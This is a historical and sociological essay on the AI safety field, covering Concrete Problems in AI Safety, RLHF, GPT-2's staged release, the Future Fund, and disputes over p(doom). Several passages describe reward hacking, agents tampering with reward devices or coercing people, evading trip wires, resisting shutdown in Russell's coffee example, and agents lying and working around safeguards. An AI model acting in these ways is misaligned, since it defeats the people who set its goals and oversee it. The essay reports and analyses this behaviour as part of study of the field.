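The worry about reward hacking was older than the paper, but Bostrom's paperclip machine and Russell's machines with badly specified objectives were hypothetical. Amodei and his co-authors restated the problem within reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The designer writes a reward function to represent the intended goal, and the agent hacks it when it finds a way to score highly that defeats the designer's purpose.

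This had already happened on a small scale. Agents had found glitches that let them win video games. An evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a timekeeping circuit had instead produced a radio, which picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer.

Amodei and colleagues traced such cases to a few general causes. An agent often sees only part of its surroundings, so its reward depends on what it sees. A designer may also reward something that usually accompanies success. A cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if the designer rewards it for using bleach, the robot may pour the bleach down the drain. Finally, some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough freedom to act could tamper with the device. If a person supplies the reward, the agent would have a reason to coerce them. Theorists, including some at MIRI, had studied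 this last problem under the name "wireheading". Amodei and colleagues placed it at the far end of a range that begins with ordinary software bugs.

The paper argued that causes shared by so many cases deserve study in their own right, even if each case could be put down to a careless designer. This argument also mattered for the field's standing, because it gave researchers general causes to publish about rather than just individual mistakes to fix.

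The proposed test used a "delusion box", a device from earlier theoretical work that lets an agent distort its own perceptions. A standard agent with access to one will learn to show itself rewarding images and neglect its task. Experimenters can attach a delusion box to any simulated environment, and a training method succeeds if the agent keeps doing its real task. Amodei and colleagues thought it would be even better to build environments where the opportunity to distort perception arises naturally, such as a physics simulation where an agent can bend the light that reaches its camera.

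Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that nobody could test a theory of safe AI. Researchers could now test a small version of one part of such a theory, though a good result might not carry over to much more capable systems. The paper acknowledged this limit for "trip wires", which are weaknesses that designers plant to catch an agent cheating. A sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire and cheat somewhere else.

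### What the paper gained and what it left out

Other researchers took up the problems and built standard tasks for them. In one of the small simulated environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent has to get from one place to another without irreversibly changing its surroundings. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which describes this task, calls *Concrete Problems* a "landmark paper". In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) describe safety workshops as a "regular fixture" at the large AI conferences NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. Safety still had no conference of its own, whereas researchers on fairness in machine learning had founded one in 2017.

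In terms of the credibility cycle, safety researchers could now turn arguments into publications, and publications into recognition, among machine learning researchers as well as donors and forum readers. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the paper. More than 8,000 people had already signed a 2015 open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI, and rapid progress in deep learning made the subject seem less remote.

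The paper excluded deliberate harm from its definition of an accident and listed it among related problems. In August 2016 Ian Goodfellow, a prominent machine learning researcher acknowledged in the paper for discussions, wrote that the most important safety issue was people using AI maliciously. He thought it "dangerously limited" to focus on aligning an AI system's goals with ours, because people have different goals and some will build AI to harm others. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane found no earlier use of the phrase "malicious use of AI".

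Later researchers kept the five problems but found them incomplete. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses them alongside a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that also covers monitoring and effects on society. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with real cases and focuses on aspects that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

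### Learning from human preferences

A year after *Concrete Problems*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which addressed scalable oversight. People can judge how well an agent does a task such as scrambling an egg, but they cannot easily write a reward function for it. A person could score the agent's attempts directly, but agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can watch all of it. The researchers therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict the person's judgments, and used its predictions as the agent's reward.

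The method runs three processes at once. The agent acts and learns to increase its predicted reward. The system selects pairs of one- or two-second video clips of the agent's behavior, and a person marks one clip as better, rates them equally good, or reports being unable to compare them. The system also adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers so far.

To connect rewards to choices, the model adds up the predicted reward over each clip. If the totals for clips A and B are R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

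exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))].

Equal totals give a probability of 50 percent, and totals of 2 and 1 give about 73 percent. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one will beat the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. Because people sometimes err even when the answer is obvious, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random. They also trained several reward models and asked the person about the clips on which those models disagreed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

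Most of the judgments came from contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description and then took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which needed about 5,500 comparisons each. In *Qbert*, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. The best-known result was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers gave the feedback themselves for this and the other new behaviors.

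People judged less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. For an Atari game, five hours of labeling would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring little benefit.

They also found reward hacking. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of what mattered. On *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped prevent this. The research program, which had begun with an imaginary cleaning robot, now had a real example of failure and a partial remedy.

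OpenAI later used the method, by then known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train language models to follow instructions, and in 2022 to train ChatGPT. A technique that some safety researchers had developed to address misaligned objectives was now part of a very popular product. Safety researchers could therefore claim the same experience of shipping products that Andrew Ng had cited when he dismissed the risk. The technique's success showed that they could build useful systems, but had little bearing on whether advanced AI would be catastrophic. In 2026 developers still train models on human preferences, along with judgments from other AI models and rewards based on automatic checks.

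### Empirical and conceptual research

*Concrete Problems* also distinguishes its authors from the people who had warned about AI before them. Its introduction says that discussing accidents does not require invoking "extreme scenarios", which can lead to speculation that lacks precision. A later section places MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in a "Futurist Community" and contrasts MIRI's work, which it describes as more philosophical, with the authors' own empirical study of practical problems.

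The paper did not use the term boundary-work, but the passage fits Gieryn's definition. The paper also drew a boundary against engineers who might see each failure as a bug to fix when it came up. It argued to them that increasingly autonomous systems needed a unified and forward-looking approach. As Tyndall did with the clergy and the engineers, the paper gave two accurate descriptions of the work and used each where it helped.

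This was a mild kind of exclusion. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites Bostrom and several MIRI papers, takes up problems that MIRI had studied, and thanks Karnofsky and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord for discussions. Its authors had reasons besides reputation for preferring experiments, since an experiment can show a researcher to be wrong fairly quickly. The division also continued within the field, where Dean and colleagues describe a tension between researchers who rely on large amounts of computation and data and those who refine the theory of rational choice.

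A small study by Vael Gates and Collin Burns gives some evidence of what machine learning researchers wanted to read. In 2022 they asked roughly 28 researchers, chosen at random from those who had published at three leading conferences, to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. Participants rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Steinhardt's series of posts, *More Is Different for AI*, received the highest ratings, followed by a talk by Gates on AI researchers' opinions and an essay by Sam Bowman, who works on language models. The lowest ratings went to Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI. Gates and Burns thought highly of both, and said that people in effective altruism, a movement that funded much of the field, tended to like them.

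In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and for the views of AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk, and wanted the material to be "realistic" rather than "speculative". *Concrete Problems* had drawn a similar line six years earlier. Christiano had helped to write that paper, but his talk came sixth.

The ranking is only a rough guide. In replies to readers of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates explained that the same people had gone through all the material in a set order and could see who had written it. Gates had not tested whether the differences were statistically significant. One reader calculated that if the top two were equally well liked, their average scores would still differ by as much as they did, 5.7 to 5.4, about 29 percent of the time. Another suspected that "speculative"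 was partly a judgment about the author's status, and proposed repeating the study with the names swapped. Gates agreed that status mattered, but pointed out that the speaker in the second-placed talk was not an AI researcher.

The study also started an argument within the safety community about what the community was giving up to be accepted. In the LessWrong discussion of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, several people noted that Steinhardt's posts barely mention existential risk. One concluded that the researchers objected to the content, not the presentation. Another guessed that the posts would not affect a typical reader's career. A third replied that an uncontroversial introduction might lead researchers to the larger worry on their own. This alarmed a fourth, who thought the community should choose arguments because they are true, not because they persuade.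 On another forum, a commenter objected that the exercise seemed to assume that the arguments were right and only the framing needed work. The study could not settle any of this because participants were not asked whether they had changed their minds.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in a large collection of internet text. The model turned a two-sentence prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a fluent news story that quoted an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, with 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It held back the largest version, which had 1.5 billion, because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. In May it called this a staged release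 and said that larger versions would follow as people learned more about the effects of the smaller ones.

AI researchers normally published their models along with their papers, and many of them objected. Shevlane studied the dispute through public posts and interviews with members of the AI research community. The thesis as a whole used 42 interviews, conducted between 2019 and 2021. The interviews show how people on each side reasoned, but not how common each view was.

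A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit and being startled by how good it was. Cameron said that OpenAI had withheld the model partly to prevent misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing". AI was improving quickly, and the staff wanted researchers to get used to caution before it became essential. They had also seen Google researchers describe generating realistic long articles as an exciting use of a similar system, and wanted to frame the discussion first.

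Critics complained that OpenAI had broken the norms of science. Some journalists had tried GPT-2 before other researchers could, and six months after the announcement OpenAI had named only four outside research groups with access to the larger versions. A doctoral student at Berkeley told Shevlane that he doubted other people's advances unless he could test and build on them himself. Other critics suspected a bid for publicity. GPT-2 used familiar methods and beat earlier models on a standard test by a small margin, so warning that it was unusually powerful sounded like claiming a breakthrough. OpenAI was also moving away from nonprofit status and raising capital that year.

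Shevlane explains why a laboratory has trouble avoiding this suspicion. A powerful new capability can bring both risk and scientific credit, so a laboratory that warns about the risk also seems to be claiming the credit. Cameron said the staff had expected a hostile reception, which suggests they were not simply after praise. But this is the recollection of someone with a stake in the matter, and a wish to lead the discussion is compatible with both motives.

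The dispute was also about where science ends. When Shevlane asked who should deal with misuse, several researchers answered that scientists produce knowledge or tools, and governments and society decide how to use them. Gieryn had described scientists using the same division to avoid blame for the consequences of their work. Shevlane argues that in AI this boundary is more than rhetoric, because the publication system maintains it by letting researchers release a model to everyone without having to know what anyone does with it.

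Yet many researchers also thought that judging how dangerous GPT-2 was fell within their expertise. Together, these positions made assessing the risk part of science but left out responsibility for the harm. An OpenAI employee answered that AI researchers could help detect machine-written text but had no idea how someone might use it to topple a government, which was a question for experts on disinformation. The researchers' claim still had some merit, because outsiders could examine the model in far more ways than OpenAI's staff could. Two months after the announcement, one of OpenAI's policy staff warned that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about releasing the larger versions.

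Some critics responded by building models of their own. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI trained one called Grover to write fake news, along with a detector to recognize it. Zellers thought withholding such models was more dangerous than releasing them, because researchers could not prepare defenses against systems they could not study. His team at first gave its largest model only to researchers who asked by email.

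Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, tried to reproduce GPT-2 with computing time from Google that he valued at about $43,000, and planned to release the result. OpenAI's head of policy told him more about the possible misuses but did not fully persuade him to withhold it. A researcher at MIRI then argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that laboratories would need a habit of caution when systems became more dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept the model to himself. The long-range worry that *Concrete Problems* had set aside persuaded him more than the near-term worry about misuse.

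Several companies also waited for OpenAI, but in August two graduate students at Brown University released a model of about the same size and quality as the largest GPT-2. Salesforce released a slightly larger one in September. OpenAI published the full model in November and reported that fears of machine-written disinformation on public platforms had not yet come true. Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed public access to a comparable model by four to seven months.

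OpenAI kept GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, on its own computers and let approved users send it text through an online interface. OpenAI could now watch how people used the model and cut off anyone who broke its rules, and outside researchers could study it only on OpenAI's terms.

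## New money and a public dispute over legitimacy, 2022 and 2023

By 2021 some safety researchers could publish at the main machine learning conferences, but the field still depended on philanthropy. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a survey of the field's grants and publications, calls it a one-donor field until governments began funding research around 2023. For about nine months in 2022 it had a second big donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund. According to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*, the fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps $1 billion. Even the lower figure was far more than the Future of Life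 Institute had offered in 2015.

### The Future Fund

By the middle of 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for work on AI, worth about $20 million. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the staff funded 69. The fund also gave more than 100 people, whom it called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to spend on projects they knew about. Staff checked the regrantors' choices mainly for conflicts of interest and possible harm, and usually approved them within 72 hours.

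A regrantor could rely on personal knowledge of an applicant instead of a CV. This was faster and helped people with no academic record, but it favored people regrantors already knew. Some of the money reached universities. Shazeda Ahmed, who studied the field at Princeton, said in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used it to buy time off from teaching and thought of it as just another grant.

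### A prize for changing the funder's mind

In September 2022 the fund announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for arguments about the future of AI. The largest was nearly as much as MIRI's income in 2015. Nick Beckstead wrote in the announcement that hundreds of millions of dollars depended on a few difficult judgments that outsiders had not examined enough. He also wanted to test the common complaint that experts could easily refute this speculation but could not be bothered to.

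The fund stated its beliefs as probabilities for the contest. It gave a 20 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human workers in any job, would arrive by 2043. It also gave a 15 percent chance that humanity would lose control of AGI and go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential, assuming AGI arrived by 2070. Anyone who published an analysis that moved the second figure down to 7 percent or up to 35 percent would win $500,000, and larger changes would earn more. According to a footnote, the figures were Beckstead's own. He presented them as the odds at which he would be equally willing to bet either way, not as the output of a tested model.

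In terms of the credibility cycle, the contest would have turned an argument directly into money, without data or judgment by scientific peers. Recognition might have followed, since a $500,000 prize attracts readers. But a machine learning researcher who thought the Future Fund's premises were mistaken would have had little reason to respect its verdict.

Beckstead knew that the fund's judges might wrongly pass over some entries, so he planned to have a panel of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term predictions, look for them. One commenter suggested adding famous judges, including skeptics such as Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus, so that the contest would offer prestige as well as money. Another worried that entrants would attack arguments the fund did not hold, and that the fund would then take the lack of a winner as evidence that it was right.

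Other donors also tried prizes, including a $500,000 prize for new blogs about effective altruism and related subjects, which niplav (2022) criticized. But money did not always come first in AI safety. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that funding was ahead of publications in governance research, while interpretability, the study of how models work internally, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its grants would predict.

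The contest never paid out. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fund's staff, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the fund would probably be unable to honor many grants it had promised. Beckstead advised contestants to save their essays for a similar competition at Open Philanthropy. One contestant, Bates, estimated the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 percent in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, and called this a radical claim given the contest's range of 7 to 35 percent.

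Other funders could not replace the money. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023), a smaller grantmaker in the same movement, raised its standards at the end of 2022. It estimated that the new standards would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year. About 45 percent of its 2022 funding had come from Open Philanthropy, and much of the field was therefore relying on one source again.

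### An ethnography of the field

Ahmed had been meeting people from this community for years as a graduate student at Berkeley. They seemed to her a close-knit group at the edge of academic conversations about AI. When Bankman-Fried's money arrived, she and four colleagues at Princeton, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, decided to study how the group worked. They published their findings in 2024 as *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*.

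Ahmed and colleagues began with the Future Fund's grants and 80,000 Hours, a career advice site, as Ahmed explained in *Episode 101* of Overthink. According to a summary published by CITP, Princeton's center for technology policy, their central claim is that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, a network of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. The community sustains itself because the same activities that recruit members also produce its knowledge.

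Ahmed and her colleagues examined four such activities. The first was online community-building, through forums and career advice. 80,000 Hours told readers to choose problems that were important, tractable and neglected, and long presented AI safety as all three. Its job board directed them to jobs at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The second was forecasting when advanced AI would arrive and how likely disaster was. The third was research, much of which appeared on forums without peer review, so that other members could build on it within days. The fourth was prize competitions. Their paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading the forums' safety papers.

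Ahmed and colleagues described many parts of the credibility cycle without using the concept. Forums provided publication and recognition, career sites supplied staff, and prizes and grants supplied money. A researcher could go through most of the cycle without persuading anyone outside the community. Transformer described the arrangement more favorably, as a way for researchers to escape academia's baggage while possibly losing some of its strengths.

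A study of this kind can show how a community recruits and pays its members and where they publish, but not that their beliefs are false, since people can reach a true conclusion in a closed group. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they could not say whether AI safety was more insular than AI ethics or any other young field. Later citation studies compare AI safety with AI ethics. The claim that the groups form a single coherent community also needs qualifying. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts and found more opposition to the standard views than expected. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of co-authorship in a sample of 200, found something closer to a trading zone, where people from different institutions exchange knowledge and resources, than to a unified field.

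The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, for which the editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, had collected papers about power in AI that were proving hard to publish. Burrell said the contributors reviewed one another's work. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had discouraged several of them from writing about power or criticizing the community, and he wanted a more supportive process. Critics of AI safety had therefore responded to rejection much as safety researchers had, by setting up a channel in which sympathetic readers judged the work.

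*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats the Princeton study as a good description that sets no minimum standard for research. As a remedy for insularity, it proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials and let outsiders check their claims. The code would make a closed community's mistakes easier to find, though it would not make the community open.

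During the research, Ahmed asked her colleagues why the study would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 threatened the community by removing its newest large donor, but within months its ideas had more public attention than ever. The Future Fund's money therefore cannot be the main explanation for that attention. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three weeks after the fund's staff resigned, and millions of people could see for themselves how capable AI had become. Earlier donations may still have mattered, because they had paid for people and organizations who were ready when reporters and officials started asking questions.

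### The extinction statement and LeCun's objection

In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement offered no argument or probability, so its influence came from the signers' reputations.

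Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He replied that superhuman AI did not exist, and that until someone had a basic design for even dog-level AI, it was premature to discuss how to make it safe. Nobody, he argued, could have made jet engines safe before inventing them. He thought language models could not plan or understand the physical world, and that engineers would have to replace them to reach human-level intelligence. He also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In his view, people want power over one another because they evolved as a social species, whereas designers choose a machine's objectives and can build limits into them. He said that if a design turned out badly, they would fix it, as they had with other technologies.

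Safety researchers answered the point about domination by arguing that almost any objective gives a capable machine some reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Stuart Russell had often illustrated this with a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off. The researchers answered the point about timing as Jaan Tallinn had answered Karnofsky in 2011, by saying that there might not be time to fix a design after it failed.

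These were disagreements about evidence and engineering, but LeCun also made claims about the people involved. He called fears of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", and in October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would shut out open research. That accusation could be true even if the risk were real. LeCun could also be accused of self-interest, since he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which released its models for anyone to download. He could not treat the warnings as coming from outside the field, as a panel of AI researchers could in 2009, because by 2023 two of the three people most honored for modern AI were giving them.

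LeCun's claim about language models has held up poorly. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence pointed out in 2026 that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents or let them run without a human in the loop, and that developers have since done both. It also mentioned thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to complete a task. Agents can do this without any wish to dominate, so LeCun could be right about motives and still too confident that designers would control the results. He remains convinced that language models are the wrong route, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds AI around models of the physical world.

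### Present harms

Researchers in AI ethics objected on other grounds. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had warned about the dangers of large language models in a 2021 paper, answered the March letter within days. They wrote that the harms of AI were already happening and came from the decisions of companies and people, not from machines with minds of their own. Police had arrested innocent people after face recognition software misidentified them, and hiring software could repeat the prejudices in its training data. Companies paid workers very little to label disturbing material. On this view, talk of all-powerful machines distracted from the companies' responsibility and advertised their products.

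The strongest part of this case is Ahmed's argument in Hendrix that many present harms have proposed solutions that governments can test, while officials who spend their time on speculative dangers may write rules that change nothing. She also told Overthink that people warning about AI's power often assume that the systems work as advertised, which the computer scientist Deb Raji calls the fallacy of functionality. A hiring program that does not work can still do harm by wrongly rejecting an applicant.

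Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. His reply and the ethics researchers' objection both depend on what governments would otherwise have done, and government documents from the period give mixed evidence. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights and jobs as well as biological weapons. A California bill, SB 1047, covered mass casualties and very costly damage but not discrimination, and the governor vetoed it. These two cases are too few to show whether concern about catastrophic risks crowds out concern about present harms. The objection also came from inside effective altruism. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, posted on the movement's forum, argued that existential risk distracts from harms people can already observe.

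None of this settles who should count as an expert. Metcalf said longtermist donors were steering researchers toward an ideology "ungrounded in science". Émile Torres, a philosopher who had spent ten years in the movement, told Hendrix that the people warning about AGI had inspired the companies now racing to build it. That history is a reason to distrust the movement's judgment, but not evidence about whether advanced AI can be controlled.

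AI ethics also had boundaries around what counted as legitimate work. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), based on 75 interviews, found that AI ethics work gained some legitimacy when it adopted scholarly authority, automation or numbers, but not when it was based on people's experience of harm. Ethics researchers who complained that speculation about the future received too much credit could therefore see their colleagues lose credit for evidence that did not look technical enough.

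The word "safety" was itself disputed. Wang calls it a boundary object, a term that different groups can use together without agreeing on its definition. At an AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with faked explicit photographs did not also face an existential threat. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition, under which the field includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That definition would make research on bias safety research, which they find does not match how many safety researchers and organizations talk.

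By 2026 Ahmed had moved to the University of California, Los Angeles, and was studying how ideas about AI safety reach the news. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she objected that philanthropists were paying for journalists in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI came from the safety field. She thought officials should consult people who study AI's social effects at least as readily as technical experts, if not before them. Her argument about expertise had become broader than her argument about extinction, because it applied to any computer scientist who gives advice on society.

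### Probabilities without a method

The extinction statement gave no probability, but many people in the debate had their own estimate of the chance that AI would end in disaster, which they called p(doom). Chuck Schumer asked people around the room for theirs at one of his US Senate forums on AI. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist because hers was only 15 percent.

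In July 2024, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor asked in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* what could justify any such probability. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but there is no record of anything like human extinction through AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid because they have counted thousands of small impacts and know the physics. No comparable theory describes technological progress or how governments will respond to it. That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as a guess that the forecaster need not explain.

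They took their main evidence from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Participants spent months trying to change one another's minds about the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organizers paid them for persuading others.

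Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a forecaster's record cannot show whether to trust her estimates of rare disasters. They imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same except that she never goes below 1 percent, so she would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and each of those events gives very little evidence about which forecaster is more accurate.

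Suppose the lowest probability she will report is ε, here 0.01. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, the gap between the two average scores is on the order of ε², while the random variation in an average of N scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Detecting the gap therefore takes around 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which penalizes squared error, it takes around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

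Those totals assume that the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, the events on which they agree don't affect the comparison, and about a hundred thousand events would be enough under the logarithmic rule. That is still far too many to judge forecasts of AI catastrophe, so the argument still holds.

Beckstead had already conceded part of the case by calling his figures betting odds. A donor has to spend money on something and may reasonably act on a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor did not object to that, or to forecasting as an academic activity, but they said governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle concerns political legitimacy and would apply even if the forecasters were right.

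They also wrote that a high p(doom) had become a way to show commitment in the safety community, and that people who already feared AI were more likely to take up forecasting it. Citing the Princeton study, they contrasted a community that relies on practices such as forecasting with a wider scientific community that relies on peer review. They accepted that an unorthodox view could be correct, but said that nobody had to defer to the "self-styled AI safety community" on AI safety. The selection they describe is plausible, but they considered only reasons why forecasts might be too high. They said that the reasons why forecasts might be too low were less persuasive and beyond the scope of the essay, because the people who want restrictions have to justify their numbers.

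One reader replied that uncertainty weakens the case against restricting AI as well as the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a prediction about an unprecedented event. They promised to defend it in a later essay. Without that defense, their argument shows that the risk estimates are weak but not which policy is safer.

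Hickman (2024), an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy. Someone who states a probability for progress in AI can be held to it later, whereas a vague warning is hard to score. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed about milestones such as test results and economic effects, so the dispute was mainly about whether skill at predicting these carries over to predicting extinction. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismissed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a misunderstanding of basic Bayesian reasoning, which uses probabilities to express degrees of belief. This was boundary-work in the other direction, since it treated two computer scientists as people who had not learned the subject. It also missed their point, because they had said they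 did not object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events.

### Speculation and the rules of science

A more sympathetic reply came two years later from Planned Obsolescence, whose author is very worried about AI. It compared science to a court. A judge excludes rumors even when they are good evidence, because a system that admitted them would convict too many innocent people. Scientists similarly set aside arguments that have not passed certain checks, so they often reach the truth later than a perceptive individual would. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide released by human activity. His argument was speculative, but he was right that the planet would warm, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus.

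The comparison separates whether an argument is sound from whether a government should act on it, two questions that people often confused in 2023. An argument can be sound before scientists can check it, so "speculative" should not mean "false", but a government may still have good reason to wait for the checks. The author thought looser standards would be more likely to bring vaccine bans than careful AI regulation, and so had more sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor than most people who shared the author's fears. Arrhenius is a favorable example, though, because people remember him for having been right. Many other speculative arguments failed, and his success does not show how often such arguments are true.

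The author also thought that waiting might be fatal, because AI was changing faster than scientists could study it. An experiment by METR, which tests AI systems, had found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When METR tried to study tools from later that year, some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to risk doing their normal tasks without AI. The author still hoped that researchers could agree on enough facts in time to justify serious technical standards, partly because each new model gave them more behavior to test.

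Narayanan and Kapoor have since renamed their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, after their view that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did. Their newsletter and *Planned Obsolescence* both argue that policy should rest on evidence that people with different starting beliefs can accept, but they disagree about how long governments can safely wait for it.

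## Where safety research is published and who cites it, 2018 to 2026

The same evidence may persuade people who disagree about AI risk, but they will want to know where it appeared and who checked it. A safety researcher can submit a new result to a conference, post it as a preprint (a paper released before review), or publish it on a company's website, LessWrong, or the more selective Alignment Forum. Each option involves a different kind of check and brings recognition from different people.

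### Five ways to publish

In machine learning, conferences play the role that journals play in most sciences. Several unpaid reviewers read each paper, usually without knowing who wrote it, and recommend whether to accept it. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. An accepted paper is respected throughout the profession, including by the people who appoint professors and award grants.

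A preprint appears much sooner than a peer-reviewed paper. Most machine learning researchers use arXiv, a free archive whose moderators consider whether a submission looks like a research article but do not referee its claims. Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023), a forum post, urged safety researchers to write proper papers. Commenters disagreed about how hard it is to get work onto arXiv. One wrote that submitting a suitable text might take less than an hour. Another thought the moderators did not want forum posts unless the authors had put in a lot of extra work. How much recognition a preprint brings depends on who notices it. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. Reviewers who have seen a paper there may also know whose work they are judging.

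A company's own staff check the research it publishes on its website, and a leading developer's name brings that research a large audience. In *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a policy manager at a nonprofit complained that everyone assumes these companies have the best scientists and must know what they are talking about. The manager was worried because the companies have a commercial interest in making their models look robust.

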